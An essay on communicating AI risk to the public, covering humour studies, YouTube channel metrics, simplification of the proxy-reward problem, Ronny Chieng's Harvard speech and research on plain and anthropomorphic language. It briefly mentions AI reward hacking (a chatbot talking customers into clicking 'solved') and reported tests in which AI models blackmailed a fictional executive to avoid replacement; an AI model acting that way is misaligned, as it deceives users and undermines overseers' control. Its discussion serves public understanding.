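All three funny versions drew more comments than the plain science fact. The published estimates imply that about 20% of people commented on the fact, 34% on the pun, 33% on the atoms with faces, and 29% on the version with both. Unlike most humour research, this study measured actual behaviour.

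People who were more amused were more likely to comment, and the researchers concluded that funnier seems to be better. But the funniest of the three versions, which had both the pun and the faces, drew the fewest comments, though the differences between the funny versions could be due to chance.

The researchers also measured how much people enjoy thinking hard. The jokes raised amusement most among those who enjoy it least, but amusement was most likely to lead to a comment among those who enjoy it a lot. A joke may therefore entertain people who don't enjoy thinking hard, yet draw most of its comments from people who do.

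A comment is also poor evidence of understanding, since the researchers counted "funny!" as meaningful. The experiment gave every participant the post and an empty comment box, whereas most people would have scrolled past the post on a real feed.

### Nine minutes a view

The best figures on AI come from AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd said in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel would aim to inform, entertain and energise people. Its first long video dramatises *AI 2027*, a written scenario in which AI advances very quickly, with possibly disastrous results. The next was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which had called itself MechaHitler.

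The figures in the table come from Messinger (2025), *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, except for the minutes per view, which are calculated from the two rows above them.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Minutes per view | about 9 | about 9 |
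| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |

The team had expected the AI 2027 video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By the time the channel released its third long video, in early 2026, the AI 2027 video had passed 10 million and the MechaHitler video 3 million.

Nine minutes of viewing is long enough to explain the wrong-goal problem with an example, but that figure is an average, and many people probably left after a minute while others watched to the end. The typical view of the AI 2027 video covered 29% of it, so only a minority of viewers would have seen an important qualification near the end. Someone who watches twice also counts as two views.

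There is some evidence that the video reached new people. 80,000 Hours gave it an early boost by announcing it in a newsletter to 500,000 subscribers, who were presumably already interested. Later, when most viewers came from YouTube itself, a larger share of the people who saw the video listed clicked on it. Messinger believes viewers are less likely than readers of the 80,000 Hours website to have found the organisation some other way.

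Viewers who are new to 80,000 Hours may already know about AI risk, though. YouTube recommends videos to people who are likely to click on them, so many of these viewers may watch videos about AI every week. *The AI Doc* was aimed at occasional chatbot users. A free video is easier for them to watch than a film in a cinema, but nobody has published a breakdown of who watched either.

Messinger writes that the team has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change what people do. She estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading the website. That range is so wide that 80,000 Hours could hardly use the estimate to choose between making a video and writing an article.

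The team does know what makes people click. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the team makes dozens of versions of each video's thumbnail (the small picture people see before choosing a video), most of them after launch, and tests them for about six hours at a time. The team has no comparably quick way to find out whether viewers understood the video. Clicks are a measurable stand-in for what the team wants, as the recorded waiting list was for the hospital, so the team could make the same kind of mistake.

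Accuracy can also reduce a video's audience. The third long video, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a complete argument for worrying about loss of control over AI. One early commenter praised it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

### Putting a price on attention

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by how much useful attention they bought per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

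adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give total viewing time. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or resources. Fidelity is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety. Alignment is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants to say, on a scale from −1 to 1.

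By this measure, good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch and Austin calculated that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about ten unadjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned their own income and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

The video-makers quickly disputed the figures. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said that correcting his costs and viewing times raised his score from 18 to 389. Miles calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, because it overstated his funding and left out his popular videos on another channel. Abramovitch defended some of his choices, such as counting unpaid work as a cost, since video-makers can't work for nothing indefinitely. But errors this large could change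 the channels' ranking.

The scores depend as much on the weights as on the data. Abramovitch and Austin weighted Miles's audience at 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, at 4. Equal weights would triple Rational Animations' score relative to Miles's, with no change in viewing time.

Multiplying by minutes is also a choice, one that gives a viewer's sixtieth minute the same weight as the first. Jeff Kaufman, one of the commenters, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. The formula scores the longer video slightly higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million.

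The most serious objection is that views and minutes watched don't measure whether anyone learned anything. Another critic, who makes interactive training videos, argued that YouTube measures exposure because it exists to sell advertising, and suggested putting questions into the videos themselves. This is a good idea, but the critic's example measured opinion rather than learning. A workshop asked people before and after how important the AI revolution would be, and the share who compared it to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. Ruth's thriller might have changed opinions in the same way.

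The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a "conversion rate", meaning the share of people who come to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching something. He estimated that the lasting rate averaged 22% and that the Observatory's media work had converted about 1.8 million people. The total depends on ordinary newspaper readers responding as survey participants did, and he accepted that his audience figures might be too high. The total also includes anyone who changed their mind for a bad reason.

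A project description on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects, proposes eight watch parties in Berkeley to measure what viewers understand and connect it with YouTube's figures. But Berkeley has many AI researchers and students, so the people who attend may not have much in common with Ruth.

### A report against a clip

Suppose an institute publishes a technical report on the wrong-goal problem, and a comedian makes a clip about it. A study could test both audiences, adding one point for each thing a person now understands and subtracting one for each new false belief, such as that AI systems attack people out of hatred.

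The report has 5,000 readers, who gain two points each on average, for a total of 10,000 points. The clip has a million viewers. Most learn nothing, but 5% gain one point each, for a total of 50,000. Some others lose a point because they take the joke literally.

| Viewers misled by the clip | Points lost | Clip's net gain | Report's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
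| 6% | 60,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

The clip does twice as much good as the report at 3%, but at 6% it leaves the public worse informed than if it had never been made.

In general, let R be the number of readers and G their average gain. Let V be the number of viewers, p the share who gain a point and q the share who lose one. The clip does more for comprehension than the report when V × (p − q) is greater than R × G, or:

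p − q > (R × G) ÷ V

Here the right-hand side is 10,000 divided by 1 million, or 1%. The clip breaks even if the share of viewers it teaches exceeds the share it misleads by one percentage point. With 10 million viewers, the required margin would be 0.1 percentage points. But if the clip misled more people than it taught, a larger audience would increase the damage.

The institute could count its readers and test a few of them, and YouTube would supply the number of viewers. That leaves p and q, which no published study appears to have measured for a popular video about AI risk. Most comprehension tests would miss part of q. Someone who answers "don't know" before the clip and "it hates us" afterwards scores zero both times, although the clip has misled her. To detect this change, an experimenter would have to count the different wrong answers separately.

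The sum also counts everyone equally. If the report's readers included the officials writing a safety law, the institute might reasonably count each of them as a hundred ordinary viewers, but that is a judgement about influence that no comprehension test can settle. Popular and technical work also do not always compete, since the AI 2027 video could not have existed without the written scenario.

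Measuring p − q precisely would be hard. If scores had a standard deviation of one point, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect an average difference of about 0.13 points. The clip breaks even at 0.01, and detecting a difference that small would take about 160,000 people in each group. An affordable experiment could show that a video taught its viewers a lot or badly misled them, but if the effect were small, it could not settle whether the comedian or the institute had done more good.

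## What is lost when a claim about AI risk is simplified?

A comedian can mislead people about AI without saying anything false, because listeners fill in whatever he leaves out. A risk claim has five parts: mechanism, conditions, likelihood, timing and expert disagreement. Shortening a single claim in stages can show which parts are lost at each step.

### One claim in four versions

A specialist might describe the wrong-goal problem like this, using "policy" for the way a system has learned to behave:

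> A policy trained on a proxy reward may score well on the proxy but fail to do what its designers intended. The risk grows when the proxy omits something of value and the policy is capable enough to exploit the omission. For severe harm to occur, the policy must also be able to take consequential actions, and oversight must fail. Researchers have documented many low-stakes cases, but there is no accepted method for estimating the probability or date of a catastrophic one. Specialists disagree about whether greater capability will narrow or widen the gap between the proxy and what designers intend.

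A plain version might read:

> Developers train AI systems by rewarding a score. If the score leaves out something that matters, a capable system may raise it in a way nobody wanted. A chatbot rewarded each time a customer clicks "solved" might just talk people into clicking. A system with access to money or other computers could do serious harm this way if nobody stopped it in time. Small failures already happen. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is or when one might come, and experts disagree about whether more capable systems will make one more or less likely.

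A comedian might say:

> A company rewarded its chatbot every time a customer clicked "solved". By Friday, every customer had clicked it. It was the only button left.

And a campaigner might print on a placard:

> Stop AI before it stops us.

| Part of the claim | Technical | Plain | Joke | Slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm comes about | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the listener works it out | No |
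| Conditions | Yes | Yes, in less detail | Only the flawed score | No |
| Likelihood | Yes (unknown) | Yes (unknown) | No | No, but sounds certain |
| Timing | Yes (unknown) | Yes (unknown) | No | No, but sounds soon |
| What experts dispute | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The plain version has all five parts and is slightly longer than the technical one, so most of the loss comes from cutting words, not from using simpler ones. But plain wording leaves out the term "proxy reward", so readers who have never seen it can't search for it and may think only chatbots have the problem.

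The joke and the slogan both leave out how likely a disaster is, but people would probably make different assumptions about the risk from each. A missing button is a trivial harm, so the joke might leave them thinking the whole problem is just a nuisance. The slogan would probably lead them to believe that a disaster is coming soon and that AI wants to stop us.

A slogan can still include the mechanism. "AI gives you what you reward, not what you want" does so in ten words. The mechanism is a good choice for a campaigner who has room for only one part of the claim, because people can work out some of the conditions from it.

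The table shows what each version contains, not what people understand from it. A reader who cannot follow the jargon could finish the technical version without understanding any of the five parts, while someone who got the joke would still understand one.

### Ronny Chieng at Harvard

Comedians rarely stick to one claim at a time. Ronny Chieng, a correspondent and rotating host of *The Daily Show*, told Harvard's graduating students on 27 May 2026 that their mission was to destroy AI. As quoted by the culture website My Modern Met, his plan was for them to capture an AI, reprogram it to side with humanity, take over its time-travel technology and send it back to defeat the current AI before it became sentient. This is more or less the plot of a *Terminator* film, and few people are likely to have taken it as advice.

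He then exempted people who use AI for breakthroughs in medicine and physics, and said he meant "the accumulation of cognitive debt due to excessive use of large language models", the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He credited a 2025 study from MIT and predicted that AI would make mediocre people dumber.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third of them used a large language model, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. After three sessions, 18 of the participants came back for a fourth, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had written without tools used the model.

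Participants who used the model showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different sensors is related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them accurately. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, some of their connectivity was still reduced. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that using these tools may have cognitive drawbacks, but none of these results measures intelligence.

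In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" when asked whether language models are making people dumber, and they ask journalists not to use that word. Chieng used it in his punchline. But the researchers had made the joke easier by giving their paper a title that sounds like a drugs warning and by using the phrase "cognitive debt", which suggests a loss that grows the longer it is left.

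Other scientists doubt even the modest version. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of its comparisons used two to four essays per group. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues contradict themselves about one result from the fourth session. If relying on tools creates cognitive debt, people who used a search engine should have been worse at quoting their essays than people who used nothing, but they weren't. ChatGPT users may have struggled partly because they were trying to quote sentences they hadn't written.

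| Part of the claim | *Terminator* plot | "Cognitive debt" in the speech | What the study can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm comes about | AI becomes sentient | People rely on chatbots too much | People may engage less with an essay they didn't fully write |
| Conditions | None | Excessive use; medicine and physics exempt | Repeated essay-writing with a chatbot |
| Likelihood | None | Sounds certain for "mediocre people" | No estimate for chatbot users in general |
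| Timing | A joke that the battle is "at least two months away" | None | Differences over four months |
| What experts dispute | None | None | Whether the sample and statistics justify the conclusions |

Chieng could have accurately said, in one sentence, that a small and disputed study found that people who let a chatbot help with their essays remembered less of what they had written. This would have got a smaller laugh, but the laugh he got had little to do with the finding. Complex's *Ronny Chieng's 'F\*ck AI' Speech Met With Cheers From Harvard Graduates* quotes him telling the students that they had been too busy giving each other As to do the study themselves, and inviting them to boo MIT. Anyone who knows that Harvard and MIT are rivals could enjoy this without learning what cognitive debt is, much as people could enjoy the golf joke without learning about rewards.

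Much of the rest of the speech was not about risk. Harvard Magazine's *Ronny Chieng Tells Harvard to 'Destroy AI' as Graduates Cheer* (2026) describes Chieng's argument that people who hand creative work to AI miss the fun of doing it. Comedians and engineers are equally entitled to opinions like this about what makes work worthwhile.

More was lost when other people retold the speech. Harvard Gazette's *Funny but serious, Chieng issues an AI warning to grads* (2026) quotes Chieng as saying "This is why you should be scared of AI", but My Modern Met quotes the word as "shouldn't". The longer quotation suggests that "shouldn't" is correct, because Chieng had just called the study's result good news and then said that AI would harm only mediocre people. If so, readers of the university's own report were told the opposite of what he said. The same article also calls large language models "language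 learning models", so serious writers can garble a claim too.

Irony survived simplification even less well. Chieng said that, according to AI, Harvard had an endowment of $56.9 billion while its graduate students were on strike for $25 an hour. He said that couldn't be true, so AI hallucinations must be getting worse. But International Business Times UK's *'F\*\*k AI, F\*\*k It to Death'* (2026) confirms both figures, and Chieng was mocking Harvard. Summify's *Ronny Chieng Address*, an automated summary of the speech, lists the figures as an example of "concerning accuracy issues" with AI.

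The graduates cheered, but that is weak evidence that he persuaded them. Students elsewhere had booed speakers who praised AI. In a Gallup survey that International Business Times UK cites, the share of people aged 14 to 29 who were angry about AI had risen nine points in a year, to 31%. Nobody appears to have asked the audience afterwards what the MIT study had found.

### Easy to understand, easy to believe

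The plain version of the wrong-goal problem left out very little, but its plainness may also make people without expertise more inclined to believe it. Psychologists have found this effect with scientific texts that are easy to understand, and they call it the easiness effect.

Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe the original experiment, in which participants read arguments for medical claims. Some versions contained many technical terms, and others replaced these with familiar words. People who read the easy versions agreed with the claims more, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert. Scharrer and colleagues describe the effects in this line of research as medium to large. They also found the effect when they compared real articles written for the public with those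 written for specialists.

Many of these experiments used fictitious claims so that nobody could already know whether they were true. So easy wording made people more confident about claims they could not check.

The 2021 experiment tested whether this still happens when people already have an opinion. Scharrer and colleagues selected 43 German university students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two supported that belief and two contradicted it, with one easy and one difficult text in each pair. Easy wording affected the students' judgements only when the text supported their belief. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect for the texts that contradicted it.

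If this is also true of AI, a simple warning will make worried people more confident that they can judge the danger, but will do little to convince people who think the danger is nonsense. A simple, reassuring article would have the same effect on enthusiasts. Since most American adults are already concerned, campaigners may be pleased with how simple warnings are received and not notice that readers have stopped checking whether the warnings are accurate.

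Videos can have the same effect. In Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar's *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 people watched four animated summaries of research, in either plain or scientific language. People who watched the plain-language versions found them easier to understand, rated the studies as more credible and felt more able to evaluate them. They were no more likely to say they would share the research or look for more information. Some participants had first watched a video designed to counteract the bias, but this made no difference.

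None of the earlier studies that Salzmann and colleagues review failed outright to replicate the effect, although much of the evidence comes from Scharrer's own group. However, in some other experiments, people found a text more credible when it included references and details of methods, which researchers call the scientificness effect. The two effects can coexist, because a writer can use simple words and still list references. But together they make it hard to predict whether a particular simplification will make readers more or less trusting.

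The easiness effect may not always be a mistake, since someone who can follow an argument has a better reason to accept it than someone who can't. Scharrer and colleagues reply that simpler words don't make the subject simpler, so a reader still lacks the background to judge it. For example, a reader could understand every word of an explanation of AI failures and still have no idea how often those failures happen.

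In one experiment, telling readers that a claim was controversial reduced the effect of easy wording on their agreement and on their trust in their own decision. They still found easy texts more credible and felt less need to ask an expert after reading them. The sentence about expert disagreement at the end of the plain version may therefore be worth keeping as a partial remedy, even though an editor would probably cut it first.

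### Does human-like language mislead people?

Critics often blame misunderstandings of AI on anthropomorphic language, arguing that people who read that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates" will overestimate what it can do. This is plausible, but few researchers had tested it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 people living in the United States who had no background in computer science or AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of articles. Two sets were about large language models and two about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. For each technology, one set used human-like language and the other gave the same information without it. The fifth set, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained unedited extracts about catastrophic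 risks, including a newspaper profile of Geoffrey Hinton and a report of tests in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive.

The edits were realistic and often subtle. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Recommendation systems were called "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.

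Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 measures and analysed them using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can also provide evidence that an effect is absent.

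On 12 of the 13 measures, the combined results for the two technologies favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference. The results were inconclusive on the other measure, about whether AI will match human teachers. The results for language models alone were less clear. They favoured no difference on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and weakly suggested an effect on the one about teachers. Loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk, was one of the inconclusive five.

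The Doomsday articles had a clearer effect. After reading them, the 97 participants had a worse opinion of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The results for loss of control were again inconclusive, and views on replacing workers and on the responsibility of users and developers changed little if at all.

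The result for society is more secure than the one for safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the Doomsday effect by comparing the same readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group. They asked the same question about society both times but different questions about safety testing. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. A drop as large as the one for society is much harder to explain that way.

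Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Doomsday readers used more human-like language the second time. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is only 2.7, and elsewhere in the article they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

The study's conclusion that content matters more than wording fits the rest of the results. But the experiment tested words such as "think" and "decide" in neutral explanations of technology, not a story in which a machine hates people or a sentence like Silverstein's, which gave an AI's fear of being replaced as its reason for blackmail. People who are unaffected by the word "decide" could still come away from a thriller believing that the danger comes from malice.

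Another limitation is that Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the articles correctly. This was sensible, because they wanted to study people who had done the reading, but it removed skimmers, who may rely more on an article's metaphors than close readers do. Among people who read about language models, 25 of 200 were excluded in the human-like version and 38 of 200 in the other. The gap could be chance, and nothing similar happened with recommendation systems. If it is real, human-like wording made the articles slightly easier to follow.

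One question in the reading test also checked comprehension by asking Doomsday readers what "goal drift" meant. But the researchers used the answers only to decide whom to exclude, and every opinion they measured could have changed without anyone understanding AI better.

A session of less than an hour also cannot show what happens after years of headlines that describe AI as thinking, wanting and lying. Almost nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, so a few pages of careful wording may have done little to change how they saw one. Hou and colleagues point out that a tiny effect could also matter if it reached millions of people or accumulated over time. To test that, researchers would need to change the language in, say, a daily newsletter for a random half of its subscribers and question everyone months later.

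### What AI videos leave out

Even if wording matters little, it matters which dangers people see and whether they learn that something can be done about them. Researchers have studied this by classifying the content of YouTube videos.

For *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, Padilla (2026) collected 514 Spanish-language videos meant to explain what AI is, and closely analysed the 31 with more than 10,000 views. Their makers often described AI as reasoning and making decisions like a person, and rarely explained how it works. The threats they described included lost jobs, invasions of privacy and misinformation, but Padilla found alarming accounts of machines surpassing human intelligence or taking control of critical systems especially common. One video shown in the paper, with 1.6 million views, has a title saying that AI has explained why it will kill us all and that experts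 agree.

That title presents one of the biggest disputes about AI as a consensus. A viewer who trusted it would be more misinformed than one who had only heard a joke that didn't mention experts.

An earlier study, *Rage against the machine?* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024), found calmer coverage. It analysed videos from 2018 for threat and for efficacy, meaning whether society can respond effectively to the threat. The videos took four typical approaches, emphasising high threat, no threat, high efficacy or a balance. The balanced and no-threat videos were the most common. These were mostly positive or neutral about AI, and the researchers judged that they did not deal adequately with either the risks or what society should do about them.

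The two studies don't show that YouTube became more alarmist, because they covered different languages and used different methods, and Padilla concentrated on the more popular videos. Videos from 2018 also predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people watch now. But both studies found important omissions. The video-makers in Padilla's sample seldom explained mechanisms, and the most common kinds of video in Schwarz and Unselt's sample included too little about responses.

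These omissions are probably connected, since someone who doesn't know that the chatbot is rewarded for clicks can't suggest rewarding it for something else. A video-maker who skips the mechanism and conditions to save time therefore has to tell viewers separately what would help, or they will worry without knowing what could be done.

Counting what appears in videos can't show what viewers believe after watching them. Someone might watch a video about killer machines and conclude that its maker wanted clicks.

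### Do jokes help lies as much as truths?

Even if campaigners learned to make funny videos that still explained how a risk arises and offered a remedy, they would face the objection that their opponents could use humour too.

In a 2017 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander called a method of persuasion a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence and stirring stories are both examples. Reasoned debate is asymmetric because evidence is, on average, easier to find for true claims than for false ones. If both sides use symmetric weapons, the side with more talent or money will win. Alexander therefore thought that people who believe they are right should prefer reasoned debate, which favours the side that is right.

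The argument clearly applies to AI, since a company that wanted to ridicule safety rules could afford better comedians and more famous actors than a charity could. The University of Georgia reports that Frank advises scientists who want to be funny to keep posts short and clever and to avoid striking a nerve, all of which a liar could do too.

Plain explanations can make false claims more persuasive as well as true ones. Scharrer and colleagues found that fictitious medical claims were more convincing when written in easy words. In a later experiment, people were more sceptical of scientific misinformation when warned that fact-checkers disputed it, but they still found the easy versions more persuasive than the difficult ones.

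People who defend popular methods can reply that technical prose also persuades readers by means other than evidence. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, and references can make a text more credible to people who never look them up. Chieng drew on some of this authority when he mentioned MIT. Evidence helps separate true claims from false ones only when somebody checks it. Most people can't check a technical paper on AI, so a page of equations can persuade them much as a celebrity's signature does.

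Some jokes also depend on the facts. Chieng's joke about Harvard's endowment works because both figures are true, and showing that either was wrong would have spoiled it. The joke about the only button left gives listeners a reason they can examine for themselves, but it would be just as funny if no AI system had ever behaved that way. A joke can therefore make a mechanism clear without being evidence that the mechanism is real.

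The more practical reply is that a simple message can be accurate if its makers test what people learn from it. Researchers already do this with plain-language summaries of psychology. *How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised studies of six choices that writers face, including how to handle technical terms and how to convey the quality of the evidence. *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of new guidelines on 2,041 German speakers. When a summary included extra information about a type of meta-analysis that researchers keep up to date, readers answered more questions about it correctly. This suggests that a sentence about uncertainty can be useful to the public, although it is unsurprising that people learn more about something when a writer explains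 it.

A campaigner could test the chatbot joke in an afternoon by showing it to a few hundred people and asking them to write down what went wrong, how serious such problems could become and how likely that is. If many wrote that the chatbot was lazy or spiteful, she would rewrite the joke and test it on new people. If they understood the mechanism but thought a disaster was certain, or impossible, she could add a serious sentence after the joke. AI in Context already chooses its thumbnails by similar trial and error.

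Testing jokes helps honest people avoid misleading anyone by accident, and if they publish the results, outsiders can check whether they succeeded. But it doesn't make jokes more useful to honest campaigners than to dishonest ones, who can also run tests and will keep whichever version deceives the most people.
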